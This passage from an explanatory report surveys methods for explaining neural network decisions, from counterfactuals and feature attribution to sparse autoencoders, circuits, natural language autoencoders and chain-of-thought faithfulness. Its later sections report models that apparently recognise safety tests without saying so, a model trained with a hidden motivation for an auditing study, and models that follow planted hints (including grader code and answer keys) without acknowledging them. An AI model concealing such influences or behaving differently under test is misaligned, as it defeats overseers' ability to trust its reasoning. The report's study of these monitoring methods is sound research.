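The first term penalises outputs that miss the desired output y′, and d measures the distance from the real inputs. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input normally varies (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. With this distance, the program tends to change only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to communicate.

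The nearest counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tested several distance measures on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With unscaled squared differences, the nearest counterfactual for one student required an earlier grade average of −1.6. After they adjusted for how widely each input varies, it required 3.5. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

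There are usually several counterfactuals to choose from. If the lender in the first section rejects anyone whose risk is above 10%, the network would have accepted the 45-year-old applicant in any of these cases:

- They used 30% of their card credit instead of 60% (risk 9.8%).
- They had never paid late (risk 3.5%).
- They were 79 years old (risk 9.9%).

All three statements are true of the network, but only the first is useful to the applicant. A lender that gives just one decides which facts the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several statements.

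Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is a clear advantage over scores. Counterfactuals are less useful for images, where a change too small to see can flip the output, and Wachter and colleagues thought such uses needed more research. A counterfactual that changes several inputs at once also doesn't show how much each change contributed. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines counterfactuals with scores by dividing the effect of the whole change among the inputs.

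### What the early tests found

The best-known tests of attribution date from 2018 to 2022. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps that mark the pixels behind an image network's output. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained the network on shuffled labels, so it had to memorise answers unrelated to the images.

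The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image through the last convolutional layer, changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, hardly changed. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures, so a map that outlines the right object is weak evidence that the network relied on that object.

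Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built so that a known object determined the label. Failing the test is therefore not conclusive, and passing it shows only that an explanation depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

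Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods at once, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees mostly compared the top inputs, their order and their signs, and 24 thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods.

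Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures, such as the fraction of the top k inputs that two explanations share. They compared six explanation methods across eight models and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

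Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree about the loan network because they define a contribution differently, so disagreement between methods does not prove that one is faulty. The practical danger is that a provider can run several methods and report the one it likes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more, but that changes the model, and two methods that agree can both be unfaithful. More generally, a party that controls a system can shape explanations like these to make a harmful model look harmless.

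### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more basic limit. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The result covers questions such as how the output responds to small changes, whether the model relies on a spurious input, and what a person could do to get a better decision.

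Suppose a model predicts risk from debt alone. The risk is 0.30 for an applicant with £20,000 of debt and 0.10 for the baseline of no debt, so any complete method gives debt a score of 0.20. That score doesn't show whether paying off some of the debt would lower the risk. If risk rises steadily with debt, paying off £10,000 would lower it. If risk instead peaks at 0.50 for a debt of £10,000 and then falls to 0.30, paying off £10,000 would raise it.

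The theorem does not imply that the scores are always useless, since a score can still correctly answer the question that defines it. As a simple alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, running the model once with slightly less debt shows which way the risk moves.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking inputs by importance, and the proof was checked in the proof language Lean. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, training can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes between models, while a stable ranking must either be wrong about some models or leave the two inputs unranked. A lender that retrains its model on similar data could therefore reject the same person again and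 give a different main reason, even though both explanations are faithful.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A test from September 2026 takes a different approach. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For Shapley values they proceed as follows:

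1. Calculate the scores for many training cases.
2. For each input, sort the cases into 20 bins by that input's value and average the scores in each bin. This gives a curve from values to scores.
3. For a new case, read each input's score off its curve, then add up the scores and a constant.

The procedure fits only the constant, so a powerful learning algorithm can't make up for a poor explanation. Selbæk and Hammer did the same with LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. *Partial dependence* plots the average prediction as one input varies, and *accumulated local effects* adds up the effects of small changes. Their experiments used 13 real datasets, nine synthetic designs and four types of opaque model, including a neural network.

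They used R² to measure how well each rebuilt predictor matched the opaque model. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the predictor reproduces. For real outcomes with two classes, they used AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted have predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.3, and two who repaid have 0.4 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a defaulter with a borrower who repaid, and the defaulter has the higher risk in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are too high.

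| Predictor | Match with the opaque model (R²) | Ranking of real outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four types | | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from Shapley values | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
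| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |
| Same prediction for everyone | | 0.500 |

The test score depends on what the explanations contain. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the R² for Shapley values fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average. The table's ranking of the methods doesn't hold for all data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible additive summary when inputs are independent, and it slightly outperformed Shapley values on synthetic data with independent inputs. LIME scored low partly because of the scale of its curves, and its R² rose to 0.762 when they allowed a fit to rescale them.

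Like the accuracy of extracted rules, the AUC of 0.895 is poor evidence of faithfulness. The additive model, which adds up one curve per input, reached 0.900 without using the opaque models.

R² is more relevant, because it compares the rebuilt predictor with the opaque model itself. An R² of 0.798 means the Shapley curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the model's outputs. Much of the match can also be achieved without attribution. Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions in the same way and, with rescaling allowed, reached an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.823 for Shapley values.

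The test also concerns averages over many cases, so it can't show that the scores given to one applicant are right. The fact that an applicant's Shapley scores add up to the model's output doesn't show this either, because, as Selbæk and Hammer point out, invented scores could have the same total.

They suggest that their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions, since an opaque model with explanations keeps its accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the additive model. But they also attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which a sum of single-input curves cannot show. The explanation therefore leaves out what made the opaque model more accurate than the additive one. In the loan example, this is the extra 0.20 of risk that arises only when missed payments and debt occur together.

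Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures that researchers use to grade explanations. They damaged explanations and counted how often each measure ranked the intact version higher.

| Measure | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 32.4% |

Sparseness and complexity usually scored the damaged version as better, which is worse than guessing. Both reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, and random damage can increase that concentration. Infidelity performed well with heavy noise but ranked the intact explanation above a shuffled one in only 34.7% of cases. A good sparseness score shows that a provider's explanations are short, but it is not evidence that they are faithful.

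Integrated gradients, like rules extracted by querying, can't distinguish two networks that give identical outputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues intended this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider attribution useful for debugging and initial audits but not enough on its own to show how a model computes its output. For that, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, sometimes by applying attribution to its internal features instead of its inputs.

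## Can the computation inside a large network be read?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by finding the steps of computation that produce them. A patient reader can do this by hand for the five-input loan network because it has only three units. Large language models have hundreds of thousands of units or more (researchers usually call them *neurons*), and nobody knows in advance which of them matter to a given answer.

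A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds to these lists in two steps. *Attention* moves information from one token's list to another's, and then an *MLP block*, a group of ordinary neurons, processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with full access to the model can record all of these internal numbers, called *activations*, but it is hard to find out what they represent.

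### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

One way to study a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. A neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings is called *polysemantic*, and knowing that it was active does little to explain why the model gave its answer.

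The best-known explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out using small artificial networks. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, and each feature gets its own combination of neurons instead of a neuron to itself. Two neurons could store three features like this:

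| Feature in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal citation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is calculated by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. If the text contains only French, the activations are 1 and 0, and the readings are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. Treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer. If the text contains both French and code, their rows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and code are both 0.5, half their real strength. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them.

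Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, a network might have no more features than neurons but store them as combinations of neurons rather than in single neurons.

### Splitting activity into features

If features are combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to find the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns them from a large collection of recorded activations. Its encoder E turns a list of activations h into strengths z for a long menu of possible features, usually several times as many as there are numbers in h. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild h from those strengths. Training minimises

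loss = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|, where z = E(h)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty matters because many descriptions can fit the same activations. In the example above, French at strength 1 alone rebuilds the activations 1 and 0 perfectly, but so does French at strength 2 with code and legal citations at 1 each. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler description, which is also the correct one.

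The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. With λ at 0.2, French at its full strength gives a loss of 0.2, but French at 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k strongest features and dropping the penalty.

Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model propose one. They can then change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes to match. According to TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*, the AI company Anthropic found millions of features in its Claude Sonnet model in 2024, including one for unsafe code. Claude wrote code with a security flaw when the researchers turned this feature up, and harmless code when they turned it down.

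Barez and colleagues describe several ways sparse autoencoders go wrong. In a poorly tuned one, 10% to 50% of the features may be "dead", meaning they almost never activate, while others duplicate each other. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. This can be useful, as when "bank" separates into river banks and investment banks, but it can also produce detectors for single words.

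*Absorption* is probably a worse problem for an auditor. It occurs when a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a narrower one responds in its place. For instance, a feature for "starts with S" may not respond to the word "short" because a feature for that word does. An auditor who searches for a general feature such as "refers to nationality" could miss cases for the same reason.

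The features also depend on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different starting point. A set of features is therefore one possible description of the model's activity, and a provider that presents it as the model's real concepts is claiming too much.

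Simpler tools often do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website, mentions that sparse autoencoders performed worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering a model towards a given concept. One alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. A probe can't discover a concept nobody thought of, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

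### From features to circuits

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out part of the computation. One of the best understood continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a model reads A B C A B and has to predict the next token. Two *attention heads*, which are separate attention units within a layer, do this together:

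1. At each position, a previous-token head records which token came just before. The position of C now carries the information "after B".
2. At the second B, an induction head looks for a position marked "after B" and finds C.
3. The induction head raises the probability that C comes next.

In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. Larger models use more complicated versions.

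MLP blocks are harder to include in a circuit. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before or after a block, but not what the block does to them. A *transcoder* learns to predict the block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Its loss has the same form as the one above, but compares the prediction with the block's real output. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later blocks.

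Researchers can replace all of a network's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder to make a *replacement model*, then draw an *attribution graph* of its computation on one prompt. The nodes are mainly features, and each edge shows how much one feature directly contributes to another. To calculate an edge, they multiply the first feature's activation by the amount each unit of activation adds to the second feature's input. If the activation is 3 and each unit adds 0.4, the edge is 1.2. A full graph is too large to read, so they remove the weakest edges and group similar features.

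The replacement model can match the original exactly on the chosen prompt only if researchers fix the attention patterns at their original values and correct the transcoder's errors in each layer. Barez and colleagues report that when the transcoder's output fully replaced an 18-layer model's own activations, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts. That is far better than chance, with thousands of possible tokens, but it means the unexplained corrections often matter. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the replacement model also doesn't explain why the original attended to one word and not another.

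### Testing a mechanism by intervention

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by interfering with that model. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compared this to studying a mouse. Researchers turn off the part of the model they think is responsible for a behavior and check whether the behavior stops.

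The loan network from the first section is small enough to show the procedure. Someone might claim that unit A transmits the effect of the earlier late payment. For the 45-year-old applicant, the late payment raises the network's score by 2.36, from −3.32 to −0.96. The test is to run the network on the real applicant but give unit A the activation it would have had without the late payment, 0 instead of 0.46. The score falls by 0.92, to −1.88, so unit A transmits 39% of the effect. Swapping only unit B's activation (1.20 instead of 0.30) lowers the score by the other 1.44. The claim is therefore incomplete, because unit B transmits most of the effect.

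This kind of swap is called *activation patching*. Researchers can instead switch a unit off by setting its activation to zero. For unit B, this raises the score to −0.48, whereas the swap lowers it to −2.40. The results differ because switching the unit off removes its whole contribution, while the swap changes only the part that depends on the late payment. Researchers who report an intervention therefore have to specify what replaced the original activation.

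Researchers also distinguish two claims about a component. It is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when every other component takes its activations from a different input. Barez and colleagues score them as follows:

- necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with only that component intact ÷ normal performance

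A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each recall the capital of France. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who only tests circuits by removing them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

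### One riddle, from prompt to answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines in detail an example published by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Reaching that answer takes two steps, from the film to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his uncle, Scar.

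Goodfire used an attribution graph to pick out 18 neurons related to *The Lion King*. When these were removed, the model answered "Simba", and its probability for "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers instead, the probability for "Scar" was 0.91. The wrong answer "Simba" is what a model would say if it completed the first step but not the second.

The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do. Yavuz investigated this with similar two-step questions in three much smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. For *The Lion King*, the test went like this:

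1. The model answers the full question with "Scar".
2. It then answers only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and Yavuz records its activations.
3. The model answers the full question again, but with 12 selected neurons set to the activations from the first-step question.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer changed to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A subset counted as enough if the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one.

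| Model | Questions where the model gave the intermediate answer | Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | Questions where separate subsets were each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

The last column covers only questions where swapping all 12 neurons changed the model's preference. Swapping 12 random neurons never did.

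These results support the two-step account, but they make it hard to single out one group of neurons as the mechanism. On many questions, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preference. The effect carried over to other wordings of the same question but was much weaker on different questions, so it explains particular answers better than it explains how the model answers two-step questions in general. Activations from an unrelated question also considerably weakened the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is disruption rather than the insertion of "Simba".

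Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a switch-off test can mislead about how a model recalls facts. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant from one question to the next, so there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

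### Turning activations into sentences

Circuits take trained researchers a long time to interpret. Translating a single set of activations into words is quicker. The *logit lens*, a tool from 2020, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there. It produces a list of likely next tokens, which often reveals little about other information in the activations.

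Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published in May, introduced a method that produces whole sentences. It uses three copies of the same language model:

- The *target* is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed.
- The *verbaliser* receives activations from the target and writes a description of them.
- The *reconstructor* reads only that description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

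Anthropic trains the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to make the reconstructed activations similar to the original ones. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train the verbaliser on, so Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to favour descriptions that lead to a close match.

As Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line. Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests as tests. In a simulated coding task that gave Claude opportunities for destructive actions, 16% of the descriptions contained such signs, although Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26% for problems from a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

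Anthropic also ran an auditing test, for which it trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data behind it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, compared with under 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, even though researchers had planted the motivation for the auditors to find.

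The descriptions can also include invented details. According to one, a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm findings by other methods.

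The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations. At 300 tokens per description, covering every token of a 1,000-token conversation at one layer would take 300,000 tokens. Anthropic considers the method impractical for long transcripts or for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Does a good reconstruction prove a true explanation?

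Training a natural language autoencoder rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Suppose some activations represent a winter scene, and the verbaliser writes that the text mentions a white jacket when it doesn't. If the reconstructor has learned to associate white jackets with winter, the false statement improves the reconstruction.

A description can also be correct without revealing anything about the model's computation. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbaliser may work out the prompt from the activations and then infer a likely explanation, as any outside reader of the prompt could. This makes Anthropic's figures on test recognition harder to interpret. The contrast between 26% and under 1% suggests that the descriptions reflect a real difference between benchmark problems and ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show that Claude's behaviour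 depended on recognising a test.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a similar weakness. They can reproduce the original model's numbers through a different computation, just as the two networks refused the same loan applicants using different hidden units. So if researchers search a replacement model for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original model may still have one.

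Interventions on the original model give better evidence. In the couplet example, a researcher could change "rabbit" to another word in the description, reconstruct the activations from the edited text, insert them into the model and check whether the rhyme changes as predicted. But even careful experiments can leave several explanations open. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that explained in 2023 how small networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were.

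Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about a network's internals by five standards:

| Standard | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random start, different settings or a reworded prompt? |
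| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors? |

Doing well on one standard can't make up for failing another. The neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment would score well on stability, because their effect held across rewordings and new questions, but researchers learned nothing from them about particular capitals. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that full testing takes a lot of resources and that the pass marks are partly arbitrary. Even so, a provider that reports only how well its tool reconstructs activations has addressed completeness only in part, at most.

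### Are neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay's main results. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative directions its activation can take. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

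The essay's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented this as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the common element is a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share.

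Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and branches into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and the addresses contained "pr" words once decoded.

If neurons combine related meanings, an auditor can get a usable label by finding what the meanings have in common. If the meanings are unrelated, no such label exists, and the auditor has to look for features spread across many neurons.

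Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

This objection matters for the 90% figure because, if a label can stretch from "iy" to "do it yourself", an investigator who looks hard enough may find some connection between almost any two meanings. A fairer test would fix the label first, then check whether people can use it to predict which new inputs activate the neuron. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. As thezvi points out, that figure is not directly comparable with the 90%.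 The two come from different models, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning.

Nanda's other concern is completeness. Even if every neuron had a clear label, the labels could fail to reveal the effects of neurons used in combination. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups. Cammarata's reply to this kind of concern is that understanding one part of a network constrains the possible explanations of the rest, as in a crossword. That is plausible, but he says it is highly speculative that this might be most of what the field needs. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper promised.

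The audit makes it more reasonable to start with a model's own neurons before building a separate dictionary of features. It doesn't rule out superposition, because a network could have many neurons with clear meanings and still store other information in combinations of them.

### How much of a frontier model's decision can be traced?

Few studies measure how often researchers can find a mechanism. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, for groups of neurons that work together, without choosing the behaviours in advance. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The behaviours included grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. Passing these tests in one layer falls far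 short of tracing how the model gets from the prompt to its answer.

The most detailed methods become expensive quickly as models grow. Training cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, took roughly 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. For a model with L layers and d numbers in each token's list, a full set of transcoders with e features per number has about

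e × d² × (L² + 3L) / 2

weights. With 40 layers, 4,000 numbers and 32 features per number, that comes to about 440 billion, although a language model with those dimensions usually has fewer than 10 billion weights of its own. Barez and colleagues consider this approach intractable for *frontier models*, the most capable ones available.

Researchers also examine frontier models, but in less detail. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and traced one fault, replies in the wrong language, to particular training data. Such findings are useful, but they don't fully explain how a model reached a decision. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, written in response to Cammarata's essay, describes the field as "very far from being solved". It also quotes a warning from Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field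 who works at Anthropic, that much of what networks contain may be unobservable "dark matter".

If a frontier model helped reject a loan application, its provider might be able to show that features related to late payments were active and that suppressing them changed the answer. No current method could show that these were all the reasons. Barez and colleagues recommend stating what a search covered, for example "no deception circuit was found" among the parts with attribution scores in the top 10%, instead of claiming that no such circuit exists. The loan provider could report that it found no feature for nationality among the parts it examined, but it could not claim that nationality played no role.

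## Does a model's own account of its reasoning count as an explanation?

Natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into sentences, but a model that produces language can also write about its decisions directly. A lender that uses a language model to assess applications could ask it why it rejected someone and get a fluent reply at almost no cost. Whether the reply explains the decision depends partly on when the model wrote it.

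### Before the answer and after it

Suppose the model outputs "reject" and the lender then asks for the reason. The reply can't have contributed to the decision, because the decision came first. The model generates the reply like any other text, by calculating which token is likely to follow the application, the answer and the question. "The applicant has paid late before" is a likely reply whether or not late payment affected the decision.

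A *chain of thought* is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Developers now train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model's input for each new token includes everything it has written so far.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard problems require a model to write out its reasoning. While a model calculates one token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long division. The paper calls this the *necessity* to think out loud and distinguishes it from *propensity*, a model's tendency to write out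 its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Some of the relevant reasoning may stay in the activations, and developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. Accounts written afterwards can also omit what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this by inserting an invented thought into a model's chain of thought, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. It finds that models don't disclose this influence.

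### The hint experiment

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons, so they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a clue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to that option, the clue is the likely cause, and a complete account would mention it. *CRoS* (2026) describes the usual score:

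score = switches where the chain of thought acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If 80 answers switch and 20 of those 80 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the score is 25%.

One way to test a model's account of its reasoning is to add a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that clues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including an answer key in the question's metadata and code that appeared to come from the grading program. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the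 time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

The score does not measure how often a model follows hints. Suppose one model follows 60% of hints and acknowledges 75% of those, while another follows 10% and acknowledges 40% of those. The first has the better score, but it follows a hint without acknowledging it in 15% of all cases, compared with 6% for the second.

### Results for newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted them better than model size did.

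*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful. The post found that every Claude model still followed them, though the newer ones did so less often. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned them. However, outsiders can read only a summary of the newest closed models' reasoning, and the summary may leave out a hint that the reasoning mentioned.

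Medical questions produced similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three commercial models followed 74% to 85% of wrong hints. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

The exact percentages are not very reliable because they depend on the judge, usually a second language model that decides whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In the LessWrong post, the acknowledgment rate for the same DeepSeek-R1 texts was close to Anthropic's published figure for R1 when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and far higher when Claude Opus 4.8 was. The finding that models often omit a hint that changed their answer is more reliable, because it recurs across models, laboratories and judges.

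### Hints that need working out

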